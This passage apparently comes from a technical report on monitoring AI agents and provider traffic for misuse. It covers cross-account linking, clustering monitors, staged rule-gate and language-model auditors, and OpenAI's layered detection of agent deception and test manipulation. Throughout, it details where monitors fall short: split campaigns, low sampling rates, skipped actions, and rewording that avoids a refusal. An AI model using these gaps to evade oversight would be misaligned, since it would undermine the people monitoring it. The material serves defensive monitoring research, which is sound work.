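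The recall figure calls for more caution because Ho and colleagues wrote both the simulator and the detector. The simulated attacks spread by collecting credentials and using them on new machines, which is close to the definition of what Hopper is designed to detect. Hopper also ranked an attack by security testers, who did not work from that definition, as the most suspicious unclear chain of the day, but that is only one attack.

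Of the 18 misses, nine came from wrong records, such as a server labelled as a laptop. The other nine were among the simulated attacks designed to avoid notice, and all nine would have been caught with a budget of eleven alerts a day. Mistakes about who caused a login also contributed to about half of the false alarms in the unclear cases.

The service firm couldn't use Hopper unchanged on its agents. Ho and colleagues designed it for human attackers who make each move by hand, so it discards routine logins by accounts that don't belong to a person. It also discards some logins by service accounts that many machines use, once the security team has approved the list of those accounts. A maintenance agent that logs in to the same servers every hour would fit these exemptions well, and Hopper would filter out its logins.

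Agents also change credentials far more often than people do. If every session gets a fresh key, every session looks like a switch to a new account. But the orchestration layer can record which agent started each session and which keys the layer issued for it, so for its own agents, the firm doesn't have to use timestamps to guess who caused a login. The firm can replace Hopper's test for a change of account with a narrower test of whether the agent has used a key that the layer never issued for that session.

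## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

The service firm's software starts every session its agents run, so the firm seldom has to guess which sessions belong together. This is harder for a model provider when one group opens twenty accounts and runs its own orchestration software. The accounts share no login, and each may stay under every limit on hosts, credentials and tenants. The provider has to infer the connection from something else the accounts have in common, and it will sometimes link unrelated people.

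### Four kinds of link

| Link | What the accounts share | Unrelated people it can join |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A network address, device or payment card | Everyone in one office; successive renters of one cloud server |
| Timing | Activity that starts and stops together | People in one time zone; jobs that all start at midnight |
| Targets | The hosts or companies they act on | Users of a popular website; firms fixing the same flaw |
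| Meaning | Requests about the same thing | Students with the same exercise; professional security testers |

The Salesloft Drift thefts could be linked by IP address, because both addresses that Cloudflare logged were on Google's list for the whole campaign. IP addresses are easy to compare, but three hundred people in one office may share one.

Timing is usually weaker evidence that accounts are linked. The GTG-1002 operators' lunch breaks helped Anthropic work out where the group came from, but millions of other people keep the same hours. An unusual pattern is more useful, such as nine accounts going silent within a minute of the provider suspending a tenth.

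Shared targets are the most helpful link for judging harm. If twenty accounts with no connection to Calder all test its payroll server, somebody should contact Calder. But the monitor has to confirm that the targets are the same, and a matching private address such as 10.0.4.17 isn't enough.

Monitors can link requests by meaning even when the wording, address and account all differ. But this requires access to the text, and two people who don't know each other can easily want the same thing.

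A correct link isn't evidence of misuse either. Calder's four administrators share an office address, keep the same hours, work on the same forty servers and make similar requests. All four similarities would correctly link them, but they are only colleagues doing their jobs.

False links add up quickly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs, so a rule that wrongly joins one unrelated pair in a billion creates about 500 false links.

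The damage is greater if the monitor chains its links, so that joining Ann to Bob and Bob to Cara puts all three in one group. Let *c* be the average number of false links per account and *S* the share of accounts in the largest group. If false links fall at random, an account stays outside that group only when none of its links leads into it, which has a probability of about *e*⁻ᶜˢ. So

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}$$

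When *c* is below 1, the only solution is zero, so no group contains a sizeable share of the accounts. When *c* is 2, *S* is about 0.8. For the provider with a million accounts, a rule that wrongly links just two pairs in a million would therefore put about four-fifths of the accounts in one group. This figure is only a rough guide, because in practice false links are concentrated around shared offices and popular websites instead of falling at random, but a monitor that chains its links needs very reliable ones.

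### Clio and hierarchical summaries

By 2024, Anthropic was linking accounts whose conversations had similar meanings. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that groups large numbers of conversations with the company's Claude models. A language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters, and a language model gives each cluster a title and summary for staff to browse.

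In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. Tamkin and colleagues say several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

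These cases are good evidence that clusters can expose coordination, but they don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many other networks Clio missed. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's staff reviewed each suspicious cluster before acting. At the time of the paper, the company did not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster, because it might include innocent users.

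A few months later, Anthropic described a way to examine one user's activity in more depth. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and one request isn't enough to tell which. A model therefore summarizes each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, so the model can write a report on the overall pattern, citing typical interactions that a person can check.

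Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues say that reports on whole patterns are harder to assess. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. But it usually summarises a single user's interactions, so something else has to link the accounts first. Tian and colleagues found that a similar method helped monitors read single runs, but still judged the monitoring unreliable.

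### An online monitor, step by step

Clio analyses conversations after they have taken place. Brown and colleagues wanted a verdict before the model acts on a request, using evidence from other accounts. Their monitor handles each new request in six steps:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** An embedding model turns the same text into a list of numbers.
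3. **Match.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and picks the closest. If even that one is too different, it starts a new cluster. Otherwise it adjusts the centre slightly towards the new request.
4. **Store.** The cluster keeps its suspicious items with their scores, most suspicious first, and drops exact duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** The monitor adds up the cluster's few highest scores. If the sum passes a threshold, and enough of the stored items are suspicious in their own right, it sends the evidence to a language model. It also does so when the new request has a high score of its own that falls short of an outright refusal.
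6. **Judge.** The language model reads the cluster's most suspicious items side by side, each labelled with its session, and allows or refuses the new request.

Suppose the monitor adds up the top three scores and escalates if the sum is at least 1.5 and each of the three is at least 0.5. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. A filter that refuses requests at 0.8 would allow all of them, but their scores add up to 1.65, so the language model reviews them together. In a cluster of a thousand requests that each score 0.1, the top three add up to only 0.3. Adding only the top scores prevents a popular topic from triggering a review just because many people ask about it.

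Comparing a new request with a cluster's centre, the average of its members, instead of with each member also limits the chaining problem, because a single odd request can't easily cause two large clusters to merge. The protection isn't complete, since the monitor still merges clusters when requests keep falling into both.

The final step carries the greatest risk for honest users. The instructions tell the language model to treat repetition across sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. That makes sense if the sessions belong to one campaign. But if the cluster has joined a security tester with an unrelated student, each makes the other look more suspicious, and the model may refuse the next request from either. The instructions reduce this risk by telling the model to allow defensive and educational work, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities.

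### Why matching to clusters costs less

The obvious way to find related requests is to compare everything with everything. With *N* stored conversations and embeddings of *d* numbers each, rebuilding the clusters from all pairs takes work proportional to *dN*². Comparing only the new request with every stored conversation takes *dN*. Brown and colleagues compare it with *M* cluster centres instead, so the cost of a request is

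$$T = O(1) + O(dM + M \log M) + q\,C$$

The first term is the standard monitor's check, which doesn't depend on how much the system has stored. The second covers comparing the request with each centre and sorting the results. In the last term, *C* is the cost of asking the language model, and *q* is 1 if the monitor escalates the request and 0 if it doesn't.

With a million stored conversations in 2,000 clusters, matching a new conversation to the clusters takes 2,000 comparisons. Searching every stored conversation would take a million, and comparing every pair in a full rebuild would take about 500 billion.

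Clustering saves work only if there are far fewer clusters than conversations. A strict matching rule creates many small clusters, which adds work and may split one campaign across several clusters. A looser rule reduces the work but groups more unrelated users together. Brown and colleagues tuned the strictness of the rule on separate data.

In tests, about 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor alone. The delay affected the slowest 1%, mainly requests sent to the language model. The delay is minor for most users, but an honest user whose work resembles an attack may face it repeatedly.

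### Test results

Brown and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated attack that split security-competition tasks among several accounts. They mixed the attack into harmless conversations from public collections of coding-agent and web-agent runs, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the higher ratio, a stream with 272 harmful conversations had 27,200 harmless ones. They tested 50 attack tasks and repeated the evaluation five times with fresh background traffic. Both the linked monitor and the single-context monitor used the same small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge.

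| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Linked monitor | Single-context monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% of campaigns at a 2.35–3.09% false positive rate | 75.0% at 2.72% |
| 100, stricter setting | 65.8% at 1.47% | 55% at 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | 85.0% at 4.30% | 85.0% at 9.01% |

In the stricter setting, the linked monitor catches only about five more of the 50 campaigns than the single-context monitor, so the gap could be quite different with another set of tasks. The evidence is stronger in the more sensitive setting, where, to catch the same share of campaigns, the linked monitor would interrupt about 1,170 of 27,200 harmless conversations and the single-context monitor about 2,450.

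Linking also led to earlier detection. Brown and colleagues counted how many harmful steps an attack took before the monitor flagged it. The 99th percentile was 25.4 steps with linking and 37.2 without, a reduction of about 30%. Higher recall contributes to this reduction because a missed campaign counts at its full length. In this comparison, the monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns with linking and 68.3% without, which lowers the measured delay even if linking made it no faster on the campaigns caught both ways.

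Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings spent two months trying to get past it, with mixed success. Their work showed that a campaign could be split between neighbouring clusters, so the monitor now checks a set of related clusters instead of one. It also showed that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates and passes on only the strongest evidence.

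As a side result, the monitor caught repeated jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), because people tend to reuse variants of the same attempt under new accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within one conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. This supports the idea that the extra evidence comes from linking sessions and not simply from reading more text.

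### How far the results carry over

The traffic was simulated, and the harmless part came from agents doing tasks such as fixing software and browsing websites. It probably included little professional security testing, which would look most like the attack. Real traffic includes plenty of it, and a firm with ten testers using ten accounts would produce much the same cluster as an attack campaign.

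Brown and colleagues also used an unusual stand-in for misuse. They treated the tasks in these competitions as forbidden, although breaking into practice systems is legal and often educational, and they say they aren't recommending such a rule. A monitor tuned this way is trained to detect break-in techniques, and a provider would still have to decide who has permission to use them.

Brown and colleagues report that linking helps less as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table hardly shows this, because linking leads by 6 to 12 points at the lower ratio and about 11 at the higher one. But the monitor does raise more false alarms at the higher ratio for a similar recall.

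The escalation rule may be one reason. Suppose one harmless request in a thousand on some topic scores above 0.5. A cluster of 100 such requests would almost never contain three high scores, but a cluster of 10,000 would contain about ten and almost certainly trigger a review. The language model must then reject the false lead every time, and the top-scoring requests it reads may not include the few from a real campaign. At a large provider, harmful requests are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and no published figure covers rates that low.

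The scores within a cluster can also be wrong for the same reason. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged whole groups of harmless programming questions about security and networking, as well as the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A monitor that groups requests by meaning would put such mistakes in the same cluster, where their scores would add up.

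### Combining meaning with counts

A host count is easy to check, because anyone can look up the forty addresses in the log, but the monitor has to know in advance whose actions to add up. Clustering requests by meaning can suggest whose actions belong together, but it doesn't measure how far those actions reached. The clusters also depend on an embedding model, so an investigator can't easily explain to a customer why her request ended up in one cluster and not another.

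The provider could first cluster similar requests and then count the hosts that each cluster contacts. Suppose twelve accounts each contact ten different hosts, well below a limit of 50 per account. If their requests fall into one cluster, the monitor can treat the accounts as a single actor that contacted 120 hosts, much as it groups sub-agents under their parent. However, a cluster is only a guess that the accounts are related, while the software recorded which parent started each sub-agent. Twelve honest administrators at twelve companies would also reach 120 hosts between them. The firm or provider should therefore require a second link before it acts, such as hosts that belong to one victim or a credential that several of the accounts used, because a stolen key that appears in three unrelated accounts is much better evidence than three similar requests.

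As with single accounts, the count misses any hosts and keys that don't appear in the text the provider receives.

### Whether an alert comes at the right time

Detecting a campaign is of limited use if the alert comes after the data has been taken. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests whether monitors raise an alert at the right moment. It defines a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alert falls inside this window.

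In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a fraudulent email, and at message 68 it sends stolen data to the attacker. An alert at message 1 would have stopped the agent before it did anything wrong, but an alert at message 71 would have been too late.

The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts. Some show a user dividing a harmful goal into smaller requests, some show a tool result that hijacks the agent, and others are harmless versions or refusals for comparison. The test covered 17 monitor set-ups. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on divided requests and 0.99 on hijacked agents, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on hijacked agents.

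Despite the score of 0.95, every monitor was poor at placing its first alert inside the window when the user had split up the request. This is a little surprising, because the window was typically ten messages long in those transcripts, compared with two for hijacked agents. Evidently, a monitor can recognise that a transcript is harmful without reliably finding where the harm begins.

The benchmark doesn't test linking, because each transcript is a single conversation. In the divided-request transcripts, one language model both wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tool results, so real conversations may be harder or easier to judge. The benchmark still shows a gap in Brown and colleagues' measure, which counts an attack refused at its first harmful request as having no delay. A linked monitor may refuse that request mostly because of what other accounts did. To judge whether the refusal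 came too early, the benchmark would need a harm window that spans several accounts and starts when any of them first commits to harm.

### The dispute over pooled data

To link accounts, a provider has to keep some customer data and compare it across customers. Many businesses have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider keeps none of their prompts or replies after processing a request.

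In June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and required at least 30 days of retention. *Covered Models*, the policy page for these models, gives the reason: "some forms of misuse only become detectable across many requests". The rule also applied to customers using the models through other companies' clouds. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, AWS blocked requests to the two models unless the customer agreed to share data with the model's provider.

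After customers objected, Anthropic announced a revision to its enterprise data retention policy on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Security chiefs from large banks helped set the terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can examine, and when a person may look.

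Thirty-day data retention remains the default for Mythos and Fable 5.1. Anthropic offers zero retention only to eligible customers, for a limited time, until the new system is ready. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

OpenAI had announced its own approach two weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's own systems or on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but none of the text, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

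Both designs should work well for linking sessions within one company, but linking them across companies is harder. Brown and colleagues' monitor gives one language model text from many accounts. If each customer's text stays under separate control, something derived from it has to leave that customer's store before anyone can compare it with another customer's. OpenAI mentions coordination across accounts as one of the risks but doesn't explain in its announcement how the system would compare two customers. The provider could pool embeddings or scores instead of text, although an embedding still reveals something about the text's subject.

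The customers with these exemptions are mostly known businesses, and an attacker with twenty new accounts wouldn't qualify, so the exemptions may weaken detection less than they seem to. But someone who steals an exempt company's key gets its privacy protection along with its access. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer when it needs to investigate severe risks.

#### How much to keep, and for how long

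A 30-day retention period would have covered the GTG-1002 case, which took Anthropic up to two weeks to detect and ten days to map. It wouldn't cover a campaign that sends a few requests a month. Nobody has published a comparison of recall at different retention periods, so the choice of 30 days is a judgement call. OpenAI also keeps its ordinary abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

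Brown and colleagues' design needs only the cluster centres and the suspicious items, so a provider could delete the rest within minutes. But investigators who learn of a new kind of attack then couldn't search last week's traffic for it.

Clio shows why privacy rules and detection can conflict. The research version discards any cluster with too few accounts, so that a summary can't describe an identifiable person. This rule would also discard a small campaign. Tamkin and colleagues therefore dropped it for safety work, where a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that even the research version can leak private information despite its layered protections, and that an outside audit reported in August 2026 didn't rule this out.

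#### Hashed identifiers and metadata

A customer could also send the provider a hash instead of each user's name. Calder's service firm could send one for every administrator, so the provider would no longer treat all the firm's tenants as a single customer. The provider could then link an administrator's sessions without knowing who she is.

A plain hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. But if each firm uses its own key, the same person gets a different hash at each firm, and the provider can't link the hashes. If all firms share one key, the provider can follow that person everywhere, even if she has done nothing wrong. Neither choice helps with an attacker who registers under a new email address each time.

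The provider could instead analyse only metadata, such as times, network addresses, account details and the volume of text in each direction. OpenAI distinguishes this kind of "system data" from customer content, and its zero-retention terms exclude only the content from abuse-monitoring logs. Metadata is enough to link accounts by infrastructure and timing, but not by the meaning of their text. It also rarely includes targets, because the hosts an agent contacts usually appear in the text of its tool calls. A campaign with forty accounts could therefore look much like an office with forty administrators. Metadata also carries privacy risks, since it can reveal when someone works, travels or takes a holiday.

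The service firm could fill part of this gap. It already turns tool calls into events, so it could send the provider a count of hosts outside the task for each hashed user, without any text. But like all monitoring by the deployer, this helps only when the deployer is honest.

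## Normal behaviour, false alarms and responses

Every limit in a monitor depends on a guess about what legitimate agents do. If the service firm allows each agent 50 hosts an hour and legitimate jobs often need 60, its staff will spend much of their time reviewing false alarms. If legitimate jobs never need more than 15, the same limit lets a hijacked agent contact another 35 hosts an hour without triggering an alert. Even if the guess is good, most alerts will probably be false because hostile sessions are so rare. The firm therefore also has to decide how to check alerts and what to do with an agent during the check.

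### Fixed rules and three kinds of baseline

A baseline is the behaviour that the firm expects of a principal. It can come from the principal's own history, its peers or its assigned task. A fixed rule needs no baseline, because somebody has decided in advance what no agent may do.

| Standard | Example | Where it works well | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | No agent working for Calder may open the bakery chain's data | Actions with no honest exception | Misses harm that nobody foresaw |
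| Own history | The checker usually contacts about 12 hosts a job | Agents with odd but steady work | Flags a new kind of job |
| Peers | Other maintenance agents read four credentials a job | New agents with no history | Flags an agent whose work is different |
| Assigned task | This job calls for eleven named servers | Jobs with a clear list of targets | Flags a detour that the job needed |

Salesloft's list of genuine Drift addresses was a fixed rule. Most agent behaviour has no such rule, so the firm has to compare that behaviour with a baseline.

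To compare an agent with its own history, the firm can measure how far today's count *x* lies from the past average μ, in units of the standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the count usually varies:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If the checker has averaged 12 hosts a job with a standard deviation of 3, a job with 21 hosts has a *z* of 3. If the counts followed a bell curve, only about one normal job in 740 would go higher. Real counts tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, as the credential reads did, so it's safer to set the alarm at the level that only one past job in a thousand exceeded. This takes several thousand past jobs, and a new agent has none. If a thief was already using the administrator's login when the firm started recording, the baseline also includes the theft.

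Comparing a new agent with its peers makes up for its lack of history, provided the firm groups agents by the work they do. An agent that takes inventory of 256 addresses would look like an intruder among agents that check eleven servers each. Comparing an agent's behaviour with its assigned task avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on past behaviour.

The firm can block an action that breaks a fixed rule. An unusual *z* is weaker evidence, so it is better used as a reason to look at the session more closely.

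### Whether agents have stable habits

Agents behave more consistently than people in some ways. A maintenance agent gets the same instructions every night, with no breaks for holidays. But models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can reach the same result through different steps. The firm can also suddenly change an agent's behaviour by editing its prompt, giving it a new tool or moving it to a new model.

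Suppose the firm runs 1,000 maintenance jobs a day, all with the checker's average of 12 hosts, and raises an alert when a job goes above 21 hosts. On a normal day it gets one or two false alarms. Then it upgrades the model. The new model also checks the servers that each server depends on, which is arguably better work, and the average rises to 20. Roughly a third of the jobs now go above 21, so the firm gets more than 300 alerts a day.

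Comparing each agent with its peers on the same day would prevent false alarms after an upgrade, since all the agents change together. But agents that all read the same poisoned document would also change together. To tell an upgrade from a mass hijacking, the monitor needs a record of what the firm changed and when. The firm can record the model's version, a hash of the prompt and a hash of the tool list in every event, and start a new baseline whenever one of them changes. It can also run the new version on last week's jobs in a test copy of the network to get a provisional baseline before the release. However, every change divides the data again, so an agent whose prompt changes weekly never builds up much history.

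The tenants and credentials an agent uses depend mostly on its job, so they should change less after a model upgrade than the number, order and batching of its tool calls, which depend on the model. A new model may check the payroll server three times instead of once, but its job still doesn't require it to open the bakery chain's register. The firm should therefore trust baselines of what an agent accesses more than baselines of its tool-call patterns.

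### Ten hostile sessions in a million

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are hostile, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 9 of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged session is hostile is

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0009$$

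or about one in 1,100. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, reading them all takes 834 hours, which is more than a hundred people's working day.

Stefan Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example had a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right.

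The provider would get as many true alerts as false ones only if its false positive rate fell to about nine in a million (9 divided by 999,990). Raising recall would help little, since catching all ten hostile sessions would add only one true alert a day. Halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false alerts a day.

The provider can also raise the base rate by monitoring only the sessions where harm can occur. If only 20,000 sessions a day have a tool that can reach other machines, and all ten hostile sessions are among them, the same monitor raises about 200 false alarms. This works only if the provider is right about which sessions can cause harm.

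Salesforce's hunt over custom agents, titled "1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts", raised one alert for every 60,000 prompts. A small team can read 30 alerts, but those two numbers alone don't show what share of the alerts were correct or how many attacks raised no alert.

### Sommer and Paxson's critique

In *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) tried to explain why so few organisations used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of research. They argue that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and treats the rest as suspect. This works only if its picture of normal activity is complete, which is the "closed world" assumption the title refers to.

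Mistakes are also more serious than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Another problem is what they call the semantic gap, where the detector flags unusual activity but the analyst needs to know whether it is an attack. They add that ordinary network traffic varies enormously and that researchers seldom have realistic test data.

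Most of this applies to agents. The upgrade that produced 300 alerts is a good example of the semantic gap, because every one of those jobs was unusual. Sommer and Paxson advise researchers to aim anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood threat rather than give up on it. They also note that traffic is steadier when measured over hours or days than over seconds, which favours aggregate monitors.

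Staged review addresses part of the critique. A lightweight first stage only selects sessions for closer review, and a more computationally intensive second stage reads those sessions in context. A false alarm in the first stage then uses some computing instead of five minutes of a person's time. If the second stage is a language model, it can compare the activity with the administrator's request and explain its verdict, which narrows the semantic gap.

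Suppose the provider's second stage passes on 90% of the hostile sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The 10,009 alerts shrink to about 108, of which 8 are true, and one person can read them in a day. In general, the rates multiply:

$$\text{recall} = r_1 r_2, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f_1 f_2$$

Here *r*₂ and *f*₂ are measured on the sessions the first stage flagged, which are harder to classify than ordinary traffic because they include the honest sessions that look most like attacks. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of all sessions may wrongly flag 30% of these. Recall also falls with every stage, from 90% to 81% in this example, because later stages can't recover sessions that earlier ones dropped.

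### A rule gate followed by a language-model auditor

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a two-stage monitor. The first stage is a gate, ordinary software that applies rules to each action before the agent carries it out. Some rules check only the action, for example by looking for a pattern in a shell command. Others also use an earlier record from the same run, for example to detect an outgoing transfer after sensitive data has entered the agent's context.

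When a rule fires, an auditor (the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5) reads the pending action, the task and the agent's recent records. It returns a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones are enough to flag the agent. The monitor is then supposed to block the action, stop the agent and keep the auditor's explanation as an incident report.

A language model also wrote the rules. It started from a single rule, which sent the auditor every action that could change something or send information out. In each of five rounds it received examples of missed attacks and false alarms and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised the score

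$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{C}{C_0}$$

where TPR is recall, FPR is the false positive rate and *C*/*C*₀ is the cost in tokens relative to the starting version.

The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of workplace tasks in which some agents receive harmful requests and others cause harm through carelessness. The test included 81 harmful runs and 68 safe ones, all on tasks not used for tuning.

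| Method | Harmful runs caught, out of 81 | Safe runs flagged, out of 68 | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 66 | 8 | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 30 | 9 | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 59 | 4 | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version used about 70% fewer tokens than a full audit, but its recall was 72.8%, compared with 81.5% for the full audit. It caught twice as many harmful runs as the untuned version with about a third as many audits, so the improvement came from better-chosen actions or better instructions rather than reading more.

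The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the tuned version missed. In five of them, the gate had skipped the important action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the benchmark records by page element number without the button's text, so no rule could have distinguished harmful clicks from harmless ones. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but was too lenient.

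Anthropic's safety system sometimes refused to process an audit request because the run contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the tuned version's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal alone. Without them, recall would be at least 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is sensible for a monitor that has to fail safely, but a good part of the result then comes from a filter not designed for this purpose. In one case, the refusal no longer occurred after the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots.

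The false positive rate of 5.9% is even less certain, because it represents only four false alarms. In a separate validation set, the tuned version flagged 8 of 33 safe runs, or 24.2%. Most tasks in that set had also appeared in the tuning data, but different models performed them. This may mean that a monitor tuned on one model's habits misjudges another's, although the untuned version also did worse on this set.

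At a million sessions a day, a rate of 5.9% would mean about 59,000 false alarms, so this monitor would need further stages behind it. The score *J* is poorly suited to such traffic because it weights recall and the false positive rate equally. If ten sessions in a million were hostile, one more percentage point of recall would catch one extra attack every ten days, while one more percentage point of false positives would add 10,000 alerts a day.

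Staged review also does not address Sommer and Paxson's complaint about test data. To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below nine in a million, a tester would need about 330,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also ran two simulated multi-agent systems, in which the monitor flagged all 20 attacks and none of 20 harmless runs while using over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But the harmless runs contained almost nothing that could trigger the gate, whereas a real maintenance agent performs sensitive operations all day.

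### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a longer series of stages. The company uses this process mainly to detect deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests by its own agents. According to *OpenAI* (2026), an article in the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI, the process covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. It also covers all internal use of the coding agent Codex.

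Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside the model while it works instead of the text it produces. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI has set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to layer 1, in case the probes missed something. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1.

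Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls. It runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space, for traffic that skips layer 0. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, which would matter for agents that work for hours within one turn.

If layer 1 flags something, an investigating agent in layer 2 takes over. It can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI has two kinds of investigating agent. One looks for security incidents that need immediate action, and the other looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it isn't dangerous yet.

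In the earlier layers, nearly all the evidence comes from the agent's own session. For sensitive workloads, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and information about past incidents, and decides whether to alert a person. It is the layer most similar to the aggregate monitors in earlier sections, and it could reveal that a single command opened hundreds of connections.

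The random sample in layer 0 is useful, but less so for rare attacks. If a fault affected one session in a hundred, the sample would give a good estimate of its frequency within hours. For rare attacks, suppose the probes had the 90% recall and 1% false positive rate of the earlier example. They would flag 10,000 sessions a day and miss one hostile session. The sample would add almost 50,000 sessions a day, but would include a missed hostile session only about once every 20 days. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic samples some of its internal traffic at only 0.2%. At that rate, the sample would include a missed session about once every 500 days.

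OpenAI published no numerical detection rates for the layers, so outsiders can't multiply the rates to get a combined one. The company did report an early alert when it replayed a recorded intrusion from July 2026. It also reported that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those based on Terra and Luna, two other models in the same family. According to Diario TI, part of that lead came from instructions OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

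OpenAI's paging schedule is the clearest sign of the base-rate problem. Because of false alarms, only alerts from frontier training page someone at night. Alerts from most other traffic reach people during working hours, and internal Codex traffic doesn't page anyone. Even with four layers of review, false alarms are evidently still too common to page people around the clock for all traffic.

### Responses from logging to paging

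AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review. In practice there are several steps between doing nothing and calling someone out of bed:

| Response | Effect on a hostile agent | Cost if the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | None yet | Storage |
| Slow the agent down | It reaches less before a decision | Late work |
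| Ask for approval | The next action waits for a person | An interruption |
| Revoke a credential | Whatever the key opened is closed | Other jobs that use the key fail |
| Suspend the session or account | All its activity stops | Unfinished work |
| Page a person | Someone can investigate and contain it | Lost sleep, and less attention to the next page |

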